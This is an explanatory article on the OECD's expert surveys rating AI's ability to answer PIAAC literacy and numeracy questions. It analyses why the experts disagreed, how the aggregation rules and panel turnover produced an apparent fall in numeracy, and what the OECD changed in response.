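# The OECD's Expert Ratings of AI on Adult Skills Tests, and Why the Experts Disagreed

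## What did the OECD ask the experts to rate?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, is known in education mainly for its tests. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) measures reading, mathematics and science in 15-year-olds. Its Survey of Adult Skills, or PIAAC (from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies), measures literacy and numeracy in people aged 16 to 65. Since 2016, the OECD has also shown questions from such tests to panels of computer scientists and asked them whether AI could answer each one. The panels did not run any AI system on the questions, so their scores for AI only combine the experts' opinions.

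The OECD has asked experts to rate AI on PIAAC twice. The economist Stuart Elliott ran a pilot study in 2016. In *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), he called the work exploratory and warned that a study of three skills could not support a forecast of employment. A follow-up study ran from December 2021 to September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and the OECD published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The experts largely agreed about reading, but they split so sharply on everyday mathematics that AI appeared to have got worse at it in five years, a decline the OECD called implausible. Much of the trouble comes from what exactly the OECD asked them.

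### Why human tests, and why experts

The OECD wanted to tell governments which skills AI was likely to take over, and therefore what schools should teach. Most earlier forecasts had started from jobs. In the most widely cited one, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, extended the labels statistically to more than 600 others, and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Two later studies with OECD support adapted the method to individual jobs and estimated the share at 9% across 21 countries and 14% across 32.

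The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) traced part of the problem to the one-line task descriptions that Frey and Osborne's researchers had worked from, which gave little idea of difficulty. A description about reading documents, for example, could cover both a bus timetable and a contract. A test question is much more definite because it includes the text to be read and has a correct answer. Test questions also come with data on how many people get them right, so ratings of AI can be compared directly with the population's results, and later panels can rate the same questions again. The OECD also argued that experts could rate such questions "without making additional assumptions about the task requirements", though the numeracy ratings later cast serious doubt on this.

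AI researchers already compared systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that can be scored. Baret, Révai and colleagues, in a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), explain why the project did not start with these. Benchmarks often covered narrow tasks, and nobody had combined them into measures of broad abilities that meant something to policy makers. They missed some skills that matter for people, and many had no human scores for comparison. They also tended to use tasks near the limit of what systems could do, leaving out those that were far too easy or far too hard. The OECD had no reason to expect that anyone had built a system to take PIAAC itself, so somebody had to imagine one, and computer scientists were the obvious people to ask.

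### Volume 1 and its doubts about human tests

After the pilot study, the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation decided to extend the method to the full range of skills people use at work. It launched the AI and the Future of Skills project in 2019 with a six-year plan and money from the German labour ministry. The first step was an online workshop on 5 and 6 October 2020, and its papers became Volume 1.

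Psychologists at the workshop reviewed ways of classifying and testing human abilities, including general models of cognitive ability, neuropsychological tests for children, measures of social and emotional skill, school tests and German vocational examinations. Computer scientists described how their field evaluates systems through benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluation campaigns. Six of the computer scientists who wrote chapters later rated AI on PIAAC in December 2021, so some of the raters had already thought hard about the weaknesses of the exercise.

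Tests designed for people have serious weaknesses as measures of AI. They leave out what nearly everyone can do, because a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help distinguish between test takers. Healthy adults can recognise objects, follow basic language and find their way around a room, so adult skills tests don't check for these abilities, but a machine may lack any of them. For example, a PIAAC numeracy question that requires counting packaged bottles in a picture is a misleading measure of machine numeracy. The counting is very easy for people and the arithmetic is trivial for a computer, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging hides much of each bottle, which makes the bottles hard for a machine to recognise.

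A machine's success on a human test can also mislead. A person who passes a reading test can usually read other things, which is why such tests are useful. Most AI systems of the time could do only the specific task they had been trained for and might fail on a slightly different question, a problem computer scientists call overfitting. The OECD concluded that it was difficult to generalise from a machine's result on a human test to an underlying skill, let alone to general intelligence. Volume 1 therefore recommended combining human tests with AI researchers' own evaluations and with tests from animal cognition and child development, which cover the basic abilities that adult tests skip. The project eventually produced nine indicators comparing AI with human abilities, which are covered in CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. The PIAAC ratings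 come from the earlier stage, when the project relied mainly on expert judgement about human tests.

### The test

PIAAC is a household survey. In its first cycle, from 2011 to 2018, about 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part, usually at home with an interviewer present. The questions imitate tasks adults do outside school. The panels in the follow-up study rated 113 questions, 57 in literacy and 56 in numeracy. The pilot study had also included PIAAC's third domain, problem solving with computers, but the OECD dropped it from the follow-up.

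The literacy questions use job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and e-mails. Elliott (2018) gave two examples in an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. The first shows a web page about international telephone calls and asks when to use a particular calling code. A reader can get close to the answer by looking for the code in the text. The second shows search results for books on genetically modified food and asks which book finds fault with the arguments on both sides. No keyword in the question leads to the right entry, so the reader has to understand the descriptions.

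The numeracy questions are more varied. Some of the mathematics is in sentences ("the crime rate increased by half"), and some is in tables, graphs, diagrams, maps and photographs. Most of the calculations are simple, but a machine has to extract the numbers from the picture or table before it can do any arithmetic, and the way to do that varies from one question to the next.

PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's position depends on how many people solve it, and a person's position depends on how many questions they solve and how hard those are. The OECD divides the scale into levels, and someone in the middle of a level solves about 67% of the questions at that level. In literacy, for example, an adult in the middle of Level 2 also solves 92% of Level 1 questions but only 26% of Level 3 questions. The scale measures how hard questions are for people,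 which can be very different from how hard they are for a machine, as the bottle question shows.

For the AI ratings, the OECD merged the difficulty levels at each end of the scale, leaving four. Of the 56 numeracy questions, 9 are at Level 1 and below, 21 at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 6 at Level 4 and above. The easiest questions require a single step, such as counting or understanding a simple percentage. Those at Levels 2 and 3 require two or more steps and may involve decimals or fractions, and the hardest combine several kinds of mathematical information. The lowest and highest levels have few questions, so each question has a large effect on that level's score, almost 17 percentage points at the highest level.

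### The panels

Three panels rated PIAAC questions, and the follow-up study accounts for two of them.

| Panel | Date | Experts | How they worked | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | May 2016 | 11 computer scientists | Two-day meeting | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving with computers |
| Follow-up study, first round | December 2021 | 11 computer scientists, six of them from 2016 | Online survey, then a four-hour online discussion | Literacy, numeracy |
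| Follow-up study, second round | September 2022 | Four specialists in AI and mathematics | Online survey with revised instructions, then an online discussion | Numeracy |

The six experts who served in both 2016 and 2021 were Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus, Arthur Graesser, Jerry Hobbs, Vasile Rus and Jim Spohrer. They are valuable to the study because changes in their ratings cannot be due to a change of personnel. The OECD found its experts largely by recommendation. Social scientists and other computer scientists suggested the first group, who then suggested most of the newcomers. The experts are well qualified, but they are not a statistical sample of the field. Seven of the 11 in the first round listed work on natural language among their specialities, and only two listed vision. That balance probably suited the reading test better than a numeracy test full of charts and pictures. The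 OECD added four specialists in the second round because the first round's numeracy ratings had diverged so widely. It chose them for their publications and conference work on mathematical reasoning in AI.

For the first round, the OECD adapted the Delphi method, a standard procedure for getting a group judgement from experts. In a classical Delphi exercise, the experts give their ratings anonymously and separately, so that nobody defers to the most senior or loudest person. The organisers then show them how the group answered and let them revise, repeating the cycle until the group converges. The OECD allowed more contact. Its experts shared a mailing list while they filled in the survey, because one of them might know of a system the others had missed. Ten days after the survey, they met online, each with a handout that showed their own rating of every question beside the group average.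 They mainly discussed the questions that had divided them, and afterwards they could change their answers.

None of the 11 experts revised their ratings after the meeting. Baret and colleagues suggest that the meeting had already let the experts explain and reconsider their views, and report that they often described aloud how they would now change a rating. Rating more than a hundred questions again would also have been a lot of work. As a result, the published ratings record what the experts thought before they heard one another, and show no effect from the step of the Delphi method that is supposed to produce agreement.

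### The instructions and the answer scale

The computer scientists in the pilot study agreed on their own ground rules before they started, and the OECD kept the main ones for the first round of the follow-up. Experts were to consider current techniques, meaning those the research literature already covered adequately, whether or not anyone sold a product that used them. They were also to allow for some adaptation, because a technique from a research paper would not handle a PIAAC question without further work. A team might need to train the system on similar examples or give it information about charts and tables. The OECD capped this hypothetical work at one year and USD 1 million, which Elliott compared to what a large company might spend to automate a set of reading tasks that its workers perform often. The first-round instructions also asked experts to imagine one system for all the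 literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

An expert who followed these rules had to estimate both what published techniques could do and how far a funded team could improve them in twelve months. Two experts could agree on the first and still give different ratings. The instructions also required a single system for each domain, so experts had to judge whether one system could handle all of the domain's questions, even though the survey asked about them one at a time. A program that reads one type of bar chart is much easier to build than one that handles every chart, map and photograph in the test.

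In the 2016 study, experts chose Yes, Maybe or No. In the 2021 study, the OECD asked experts how confident they were that AI could carry out the task. They could pick one of five percentages in steps of 25, where 0% meant No, 50% meant Maybe and 100% meant Yes, or they could answer Don't know. The OECD defined 25% as meaning that AI probably cannot do the task, and 0% as meaning that the expert is quite certain it cannot. Each percentage therefore combines the expert's judgment of AI with their confidence in that judgment. To compare the two years, the OECD converted the 2021 answers to the 2016 scale, counting 0% and 25% as No, 50% as Maybe, and 75% and 100% as Yes.

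The follow-up survey also asked experts to explain each rating in writing and, where they doubted that AI could do the whole task, to name any parts it could do. The OECD did this to address the bottle problem. Some experts had proposed a more thorough approach, listing the abilities each question requires and rating AI on each one, but the panel would first have had to agree on a list.

### From 11 answers to one score

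The OECD has combined the ratings in two ways. In the pilot study, Elliott used the average rule, in which AI's score on a question is the mean of all the experts' ratings. For the follow-up study, the OECD preferred the majority rule, in which a question counts as solvable by AI if more experts answered Yes than No, ignoring answers of Maybe or Don't know. AI's score at a difficulty level is then the share of questions at that level that count as solvable, excluding those with a tied vote. The OECD also calculated variants that gave less weight to unsure answers or counted a Maybe as half a Yes, and it applied the majority rule to the 2016 ratings to compare the two studies.

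An invented question shows the difference. Suppose that five of 11 experts answer No (0%), four answer Yes (100%) and two answer Maybe (50%). Under the majority rule the two Maybes disappear, No wins by 5 votes to 4, and the question counts as not solvable. Under the average rule the score is

(5 × 0 + 4 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 11 = 500 / 11 ≈ 45%.

If one expert then switches from No to Yes, the majority rule counts the question as a success instead of a failure, while the average rises by about nine percentage points, to 55%. If the question is one of the six hardest in numeracy, that switch raises AI's score at that level by almost 17 percentage points under the majority rule and by 1.5 points under the average rule.

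The majority rule gives a clear answer and loses little information when a panel is nearly unanimous. But it treats a vote of 6 to 5 the same as a vote of 11 to 0, so one person can decide the result on a divided panel. The majority can also outvote the one expert who knows of a system that works, so in the pilot study Elliott tried an alternative count, which accepted a question as solvable if at least three experts thought it was. The average rule is steadier, but it hides disagreement too. If all eleven experts answer Maybe, the average is 50%. The average is the same if five are certain that AI can do the task, five are certain that it cannot, and one is undecided.

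## How far did the experts disagree?

In the follow-up study, the experts' ratings gave AI a score of 80% in literacy and 66% in numeracy. The votes on numeracy were so close that the 66% is much less reliable than the 80%. The table compares the results, using figures from the OECD's follow-up report. The numeracy figures combine both rounds.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
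| AI's estimated score (majority rule) | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Questions with two-thirds agreement | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| Maybe and Don't know answers | 20% | 12% |

The size of the majority is the share of experts who gave the more common answer to a question, Yes or No, ignoring those who answered Maybe or Don't know. On a typical literacy question, about nine of the 11 experts answered Yes or No, and they split roughly 7 to 2. On a typical numeracy question, about 13 of the 15 answered Yes or No, and they split roughly 8 to 5. The agreement in numeracy was very weak. If 13 people each tossed a coin, the larger group would contain 61% of them on average, and the numeracy majorities averaged 62%. With nine people, the larger group would contain 64% on average, well below the 78% in literacy.

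The OECD also counted the questions on which at least two-thirds of the Yes and No answers agreed. In literacy, the experts reached this threshold on all 7 of the easiest questions and 34 of the 38 at Levels 2 and 3, but only 7 of the 12 hardest. In numeracy, they reached it on 2 of the 9 easiest questions, 11 of the 21 at Level 2, 4 of the 20 at Level 3 and 1 of the 6 hardest. When the OECD applied a stricter version that gave less weight to the hesitant answers of 25% and 75%, the experts reached the threshold on 30 literacy questions but only 3 numeracy questions, which the OECD considered far too few for evaluating AI's numeracy.

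The numeracy experts were more certain of their answers than the literacy experts, even though they disagreed more. They answered Maybe or Don't know only 12% of the time, compared with 20% in literacy, and each of the 56 numeracy questions received both a confident Yes and a confident No. As the questions became harder for people, from the lowest difficulty level to the highest, the share of uncertain answers rose from 8% to 23% in literacy but fell from 17% to 8% in numeracy. Leaving out the ten numeracy questions with the most uncertain answers made little difference to AI's score, so the experts' uncertainty did not cause the close votes.

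In the OECD's comparison with adults, AI's literacy score of 80% falls between those of an adult in the middle of Level 3 (67%) and one in the middle of Level 4 (86%). Its numeracy score of 66% falls between Level 2 (52%) and Level 3 (74%). But AI's numeracy results varied less with difficulty than an adult's would. The experts' votes gave AI 67% on the easiest questions, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% on the hardest. An adult in the middle of Level 2 would solve 89% of the easiest questions and do much worse on the hard ones. This is partly because some tasks, such as recognising objects in a picture, are harder for machines than for people. We would also expect this pattern from experts who disagreed more about AI in general than about particular questions.

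### The spread between individual experts

The experts' individual averages support the second explanation. In literacy, their average ratings of AI ranged from 46% to 100%, and most were in the upper half of the scale. In numeracy, the averages covered the whole scale. Five of the 15 experts averaged between 0% and 20%, and four averaged between 80% and 100%. An expert who said AI couldn't answer one numeracy question usually said the same about most of the others, so the result of a vote depended heavily on how many optimists and pessimists were on the panel.

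In Volume 2, the OECD measured this spread with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an expert's average and the panel's mean. For numeracy, it was 22.3 percentage points in 2016, 35.1 in the first round of the follow-up study and 24.0 in the second. Eleven experts spaced evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of about 33, so the first-round panel was slightly more divided than an evenly spaced one. The standard deviation was lower, at 14.5 to 17.3, in the literacy ratings and in a separate 2022 study of AI and PISA science questions.

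Numeracy divided the experts more than literacy even in 2016, although the average majorities that year were almost the same, at 74% in numeracy and 75% in literacy. Those figures exclude Maybe answers, and about half of the numeracy questions received at least three uncertain answers. In the follow-up study, only 18% of numeracy questions did, even though the panel was larger. The improvement in the second round is hard to interpret because it comes from four people. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ratings and two were in the middle, so replacing any one of them could have changed the figure a lot.

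The OECD counts the two camps differently in different places, partly because it is describing different panels:

| Where the count appears | Panel | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up report, chapter on methods | 11 first-round experts | 4 | 4 |
| Follow-up report, chapters on results | All 15 experts | 5 | 4 |
| Follow-up report, closing chapter | All 15 experts | 5 | 5 |
| Volume 2 | 11 first-round experts | 5 | 4 |

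The last row appears to be a mistake. The fifth-lowest rater was Dan Hendrycks, who took part only in the second round, so the first round had four pessimists. The number of optimists depends on how hesitant answers are counted. An expert who answered 75% to every question would average 75% on the original scale, but 100% after the OECD converted these answers to Yes and No. After that conversion, six of the 15 experts averaged 95% or more.

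### The apparent fall in numeracy

The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, a chapter of the follow-up report, compares the pilot and follow-up studies under the majority rule. In literacy, AI's score rose from 55% to 80%. The score was already 100% on the easiest questions. It rose by 22 points to 93% at Level 2, by 20 points to 68% at Level 3, and by 50 points to 70% on the hardest questions. Researchers had introduced large pre-trained language models such as GPT and BERT in 2018, so a large improvement in reading was to be expected.

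In numeracy, AI's score fell by 14 percentage points, from about 80% to 66%. This is unlikely to be a real decline, since any technique that worked in 2016 was still available in 2021. The fall was small at the two lower difficulty levels and much larger at the two higher ones. The OECD gives the Level 3 fall as 19 points in the follow-up report and 16 in Volume 2, and doesn't explain the difference. A single question at that level is worth at least five points, which is more than the discrepancy.

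At Level 4 and above, the score fell by 35 points, the largest fall in the results, but this level has only six questions. The follow-up experts reached a majority on five of them and judged that AI could solve two, which gives 40%. The 2016 score must therefore have been 75%, which is only possible with three out of four. The fall came from one fewer question that AI was judged able to solve and one more question on which the experts reached a majority.

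At Level 3 and above, the OECD found similar numbers of Yes and No votes in both studies, and one vote usually decided whether AI passed a question. The majority rule can therefore exaggerate a change in the experts' opinions. Suppose the 2016 panel had voted 6 to 5 in favour of AI on all six of the hardest questions, and the 15 follow-up experts had voted 8 to 7 against it on all six. Under the majority rule, AI's score would fall from 100% to 0%. Under the average rule, it would fall from 55% to 47%, because the share of experts who said Yes had hardly changed.

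When the OECD recalculated both years with the average rule, the numeracy rating still fell, but by less at Level 3 and above. The smaller fall better describes how the votes changed, though the OECD warned that averages near 50% on these questions reflect a divided panel rather than middling AI performance. The rating also fell when each Maybe was counted as half a Yes.

The four specialists who joined in the second round do not explain the fall. Their votes gave AI a score 12 points lower than the first-round panel's at Level 2, but somewhat higher scores at the other levels. The OECD concluded that neither the change in expertise nor the revised instructions had much effect on the group's result. Comparing the specialists' scores with the first panel's gives only weak evidence, because four people can easily tie 2 to 2, and the majority rule drops tied questions.

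### The experts who rated AI twice

Six experts served on both the pilot and follow-up panels, and their ratings suggest that AI's numeracy had improved. The table gives each expert's average numeracy rating, counting only Yes and No answers.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% | +47 |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% | +29 |
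| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% | +7 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% | −3 |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% | −68 |
| **Mean of all six** | **58%** | **67%** | **+8** |
| **Mean without Rus** | **56%** | **80%** | **+24** |

Four of the six raised their ratings, three of them by a lot. Hobbs and Spohrer had little room to go higher, because both had already given AI more than 90% in 2016. Rus changed his rating the most, and his drop cancels more than half of the other five experts' combined rise. He told the OECD that he had imagined a more general system in 2021, so his two ratings aren't really comparable. That is a good reason to look at the results without him, although removing someone after seeing their answers is risky. The median change among all six, which is less sensitive to one extreme answer, is a rise of 18 points.

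Under the majority rule, the ratings of the same six experts, who served on both panels, show a much larger improvement. AI's score rose from 54% in 2016 to 93% in 2021 at Level 3, from 20% to 60% on the hardest questions, and from around 70% to 86% at Level 2 and below. Rus has little effect on these figures because he has only one vote on each question, however far his ratings fall. With the full panels, the majority rule produced a large fall instead.

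The difference comes from the experts who left and those who replaced them. The OECD's chapter gives exact numeracy averages only for the six repeat raters, but its chart ranks all the experts from lowest to highest, which limits what the others' averages could be. As a group, the five who left after 2016 must have averaged between 77% and 90%, and the five newcomers in the first round between 40% and 45%. Three of the newcomers, Michael Witbrock, Chandra Bhagavatula and José Hernández-Orallo, were among the lowest raters, while Anthony Cohn and Yvette Graham gave AI nearly full marks.

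Replacing the experts who left with the newcomers lowers the average of an 11-person panel by roughly 15 to 23 points. Changes in the six repeat raters' answers raised it by about five points, so the turnover was more than enough to turn a modest rise into a fall. This does not show that the newcomers were wrong about AI or that the people who left were right. The turnover could have distorted the literacy result too, but the six repeat raters' literacy ratings moved in the same direction as the full panels'. In 2016, the six judged by majority vote that AI could answer 48% of the literacy questions. In 2021, they put it at 85%, a larger rise than the full panels showed. Only one of them, Rus, lowered his average literacy rating.

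### The significance tests

The OECD used t-tests to check whether the changes in the experts' averages were larger than chance would easily produce. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. They also choose between a two-sided test, which counts large differences in either direction, and a one-sided test, which counts only a rise or only a fall. When the result goes in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one.

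The OECD did not state whether its tests were one-sided or two-sided, but this can be worked out from the t-values and the number of experts. Three of its four p-values match one-sided tests, and the fourth matches a two-sided test. The last column of the table gives recalculated two-sided p-values for all four.

| Change in average ratings | t-value (degrees of freedom) | Reported p | OECD's verdict | Two-sided p |
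|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy rise, full panels | 1.5 (20) | 0.08 | Significant | 0.15 |
| Literacy rise, six repeat raters | 2.0 (5) | 0.05 | Significant | 0.10 |
| Numeracy fall, full panels | 0.89 (24) | 0.19 | Not significant | 0.38 |
| Numeracy rise, six repeat raters | 0.49 (5) | 0.65 | Not significant | 0.65 |

The OECD called the literacy rise between the full panels significant at p = 0.08 on a one-sided test, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and passes only at the looser 0.10. A one-sided test is defensible for literacy because there were good reasons to expect improvement before anyone collected the ratings. The same reasoning applies to numeracy, but there the OECD used a one-sided test for the unexpected fall and a two-sided test for the repeat raters' rise. With two-sided tests throughout, none of the four changes is significant at 0.05.

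The tests have other weaknesses. Those on the full panels treat the two groups as separate samples, although six people belonged to both. They also treat the experts as random draws from a larger population, although the OECD recruited them largely through recommendations. The tests on the repeat raters avoid the first problem but include very few people. In numeracy, the six experts' changes varied so much that the average rise would have had to be about 44 points to be significant in a two-sided test. Without Rus, the average rise of 24 points has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, but this figure is hard to trust because it leaves out the expert whose rating fell the most.

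Other evidence that AI had improved at literacy is stronger than these p-values. Five of the six repeat raters raised their scores, the majority results rose at every level where they could, and the experts could point to new language models that explained the change. In numeracy, the full panels' ratings and the repeat raters' ratings moved in opposite directions, and neither change was clearly larger than chance could explain.

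## Why did the experts disagree, and what did the OECD change?

The experts disagreed about numeracy mainly because some pictured a program built for one type of question, while others pictured a single system that could handle everyday mathematics in general. The OECD drew this conclusion from the experts' written comments and from the discussion that followed the first round.

In the first round, the OECD asked experts to consider one system per domain, but some judged each question, or group of similar questions, as a separate problem. The OECD notes in Volume 2 that AI researchers usually train and evaluate their systems this way.

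### The travel log

Numeracy question 20, at Level 2, shows a logbook in which a salesperson records the miles she drives on work trips. The test taker must calculate her expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. With invented figures, a one-day trip of 150 miles at $0.40 a mile, plus $30 for the day, comes to 150 × $0.40 + $30 = $90.

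The optimists argued that a team could take a general question-answering system and train it further on similar tables. The pessimists accepted that this might work for the travel log, but they gave the question low ratings because they doubted that one system could answer it and every other question in the test.

Scope also helps explain why the ratings varied more between experts than between questions. An expert who asks whether one system could pass the whole test will give much the same answer to every question, however easy. That expert can also be confident, which fits the small number of Maybe answers in numeracy.

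The clearest evidence comes from Vasile Rus, who rated the same test under both readings and whose numeracy average fell by 68 points. According to the OECD, in 2021 he had in mind a system that could do the tasks as flexibly as a person. His literacy rating fell for the same reason, and he had not become more pessimistic about the technology. This is one man's account of his own ratings, but it suggests that a change of scope can move an expert's rating most of the way across the scale.

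The same ambiguity affected the literacy test. One question shows a newspaper article with two bar charts and asks which two countries fall within a certain range. The panel discussed it at length, with much the same arguments as for the travel log. Experts also disagreed about how much understanding the reading questions required. Some thought a system could find many answers by matching the wording of the question to the text, while others thought a system for the whole test would have to interpret what the text meant.

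Scope probably mattered less in literacy because most of the questions consist of text, so one language model could plausibly attempt nearly all of them. The numeracy test has many more graphs, maps, tables and pictures. The experts also knew of benchmarks that resembled the literacy questions, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which tests whether a system can answer questions about a passage. They had no similar benchmarks for numeracy. They told the OECD that the numeracy questions were not inherently harder for AI, but that researchers had shown little interest in such questions because the questions had few practical applications.

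### Three ways to build one system

The experts spent much of the discussion on how to build a single system for the whole numeracy test, and they focused mostly on three designs. One of the optimists proposed a separate program for each type of question, each trained on a huge amount of similar material. A classifier would identify the type of question and send it to the right program. The experts thought this was possible with the techniques of the time, but that the system would work only on PIAAC and might fail if a question were changed slightly.

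One expert in the middle of the range preferred to build components for underlying abilities, such as understanding language, processing images and reasoning by analogy, and then combine them. Some low raters favoured a multimodal system, which learns from text, images and other data together and trains on many tasks at once. They expected this approach to produce more general reasoning, but gave low ratings because it was still under development in 2021.

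Telling the experts to imagine one system could not settle the argument, because the optimist's design, a classifier in front of many narrow programs, is technically one system. The designs differ in whether they could handle a new question of a similar kind, as people who pass PIAAC usually can.

### Obstacles outside mathematics

Some low ratings had little to do with mathematics. In the bottle-counting question, for example, the obstacle was vision. In the follow-up survey, the OECD tried to separate out such obstacles by asking experts which parts of a task AI could do, but only a few answered, and the OECD stopped asking in later surveys.

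The response format caused similar trouble. Some PIAAC questions require test takers to click on the right answer or highlight a passage, and the experts thought this might be difficult for computers even when they could work out the answer.

The experts also disagreed about whether a larger budget would be enough. The more optimistic ones said that with more than USD 10 million, instead of USD 1 million, developers could build systems that mastered the literacy test. The pessimists replied that a general system needed major technical advances, which more money would not guarantee.

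### The revised instructions

Since none of the 11 first-round experts changed a rating after the discussion, the OECD changed the task. It held a second workshop with some of them to go over its proposals, and then made these revisions for the second round:

- **Description of the test:** Experts received a summary of the skills PIAAC measures, the situations in which people use them and the formats of the questions.
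- **Examples:** The summary included nine questions of low, medium and high difficulty.
- **One system:** Experts had to describe an AI system for the whole domain, and then rate that system on each question.
- **Budget:** The imagined project grew from USD 1 million to the size of a major commercial AI development project.
- **Format:** Experts could assume that someone had converted a question to remove trivial obstacles, such as clicking.

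The four specialists in AI and mathematics who used these instructions in September 2022 said the instructions were clear. They did not think the variety of questions made it hard to rate a single system, but their ratings still diverged.

This time the specialists disagreed about timing. Research on AI and mathematics had moved quickly since the first round. Google had released Minerva, a language model adapted for quantitative problems, and several laboratories were working on models that could process both images and text. The three specialists with middle to high ratings thought AI was so close to solving the test that the imagined project would succeed in less than a year. The lowest rater judged existing AI systems, which could not yet solve the test, but he agreed that they probably would within a year.

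The OECD does not name him in its account of the discussion, but its chart of individual ratings shows that he was Dan Hendrycks. He was the lead author of MATH, a major benchmark for mathematical reasoning, so he probably didn't give low ratings because he was unfamiliar with the field.

The instructions made this disagreement likely, because they limited experts to current techniques but allowed a year of development. The extra year would matter little in a slow-moving field, but in 2022 it covered much of the progress that the specialists expected, so they had to decide whether to count it. The larger budget may have made the problem worse, because a major commercial project could do substantial research of its own. The OECD concluded that future instructions should use shorter time frames.

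The second round is weak evidence about which revisions worked, because the OECD changed the instructions and the panel at the same time. The OECD says in Volume 2 that the specialists found the task easier partly because they knew the field better, so they might have understood the original instructions too.

### What the experts agreed on

The OECD summed up the second round as "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement", and in Volume 2 it applied the phrase to the project's test ratings more broadly. The experts did agree on some points. Those on both sides in the first round accepted that it is easier to build tailored systems for narrow tasks than a general system for all of them. The four specialists agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would. Most experts in each round also expected AI to be able to answer all the numeracy questions by 2026.

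This agreement would not have helped a policymaker much. It is close to a truism that narrow systems are easier to build than general ones. A system that answers 10% of the questions and one that answers 90% would both fit the statement that AI cannot yet solve the test. The forecast for 2026 is more useful, but the study was supposed to measure what AI could already do.

The two readings of scope are also useful for different policy questions. A company that processes thousands of travel claims needs only a program that reads travel logs, so the narrow reading is relevant to whether it will automate that work. An education ministry deciding how much mathematics to teach needs to know whether AI can handle numeracy in general, so the broad reading is more useful to it. The combined score of 66% mixes the two readings, so it can't be used to settle either question.

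The OECD could have asked each expert to rate every question twice, once for a system built for that type of question and once for a system that handles the whole domain. This would have produced two usable scores and tested the OECD's explanation. If the experts disagreed mainly because they assumed systems of different scope, they should have agreed much more closely on each separate rating. Neither round included this comparison, so the evidence for the explanation is mostly what the experts said about their own reasoning.

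### A rival explanation

The OECD offers another possible reason why the experts agreed less on numeracy in the follow-up than in the pilot study. In 2016, researchers had not yet widely applied large language models to mathematics. Many experts were unsure because they had little information, but those who answered Yes or No had the same few findings to go on and tended to agree. By 2021 there was much more research, which may have made experts more confident while also giving them more to disagree about.

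The explanation fits the numeracy figures, since uncertain answers became rarer as the majorities shrank. It fits literacy less well, because the average majority there rose slightly even though research on language models grew enormously over the same five years. The first-round experts also described the numeracy questions as a neglected area, which is hard to reconcile with there being many relevant findings. New research probably contributed to the second-round split, where the specialists disagreed about how to treat rapid progress, but it does not explain Rus's ratings or the argument over the travel log.

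### A larger panel for PISA science

In 2022 the OECD tested whether a larger panel would give better results. Its PIAAC studies had relied on small groups that discussed their answers. Another approach is to average separate ratings from many people, in the hope that individual errors cancel out. The OECD tried both approaches on 20 published science questions from PISA, using the revised instructions.

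Twelve core experts from the earlier work received the questions in advance, rated them online and then met to discuss the results. The OECD also contacted 189 other computer scientists. Of these, 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey, without seeing the questions in advance or having contact with one another. The table shows each group's average confidence that AI could answer the questions.

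| Difficulty of PISA question | 12 core experts | 33 new experts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (PISA Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% | 5 |
| Medium (PISA Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Hard (PISA Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% | 11 |

Both groups were less confident about harder questions, and the individual experts' averages varied by similar amounts in each group. The OECD also found that the ratings broadly matched GPT-3.5's results on 16 of the questions. It concluded that more experts added little, and decided to keep using small groups of experts it already knew, in large part because regular large surveys would be expensive. Recruitment had been difficult, and money had strongly influenced people's decisions to take part.

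The conclusion about cost is reasonable, but the study is weaker evidence on whether a larger panel would have helped with numeracy, because the science questions are mostly text and experts already agreed fairly well about text. The new experts were also consistently more pessimistic, and on the hard questions the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of 50%.

A rough calculation shows what a larger numeracy panel could have achieved. The standard error of an average, which measures how much it would typically vary from one randomly chosen panel to another, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts. In the first round of numeracy the standard deviation was 35.1 points, so the standard errors for 11 and 33 experts would be

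35.1 / √11 ≈ 10.6 points and 35.1 / √33 ≈ 6.1 points.

With 33 experts, the result would have depended less on who was on the panel. But however many experts took part, the average would still have combined ratings of narrow systems with ratings of general ones.

### Ratings of occupational tasks

The OECD also asked experts about practical work, using tasks from exams that people take to qualify for occupations in fields such as nursing and product design. Many of the tasks involved robotics as well as AI. Experts rated whole tasks and their subtasks, and a further exercise used scales for separate capabilities. These methods resemble the more thorough approach that some experts had suggested after the bottle question.

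The experts still had trouble agreeing. In its foreword to Volume 2, the OECD concludes that experts can struggle to reach consensus, particularly in novel domains, and that real work is complex enough to need several kinds of measures.

### The AI Capability Indicators

The OECD therefore decided to combine expert judgement with direct tests, in which researchers run AI systems on tasks and mark the results. Besides producing disagreement, the surveys had taken several hours of each expert's time, and recruiting the experts had taken a lot of staff time. The OECD still wanted experts to choose and interpret the tests, and to judge abilities that nobody had tested properly, either because automating them had no obvious commercial value or because they were clearly beyond current AI.

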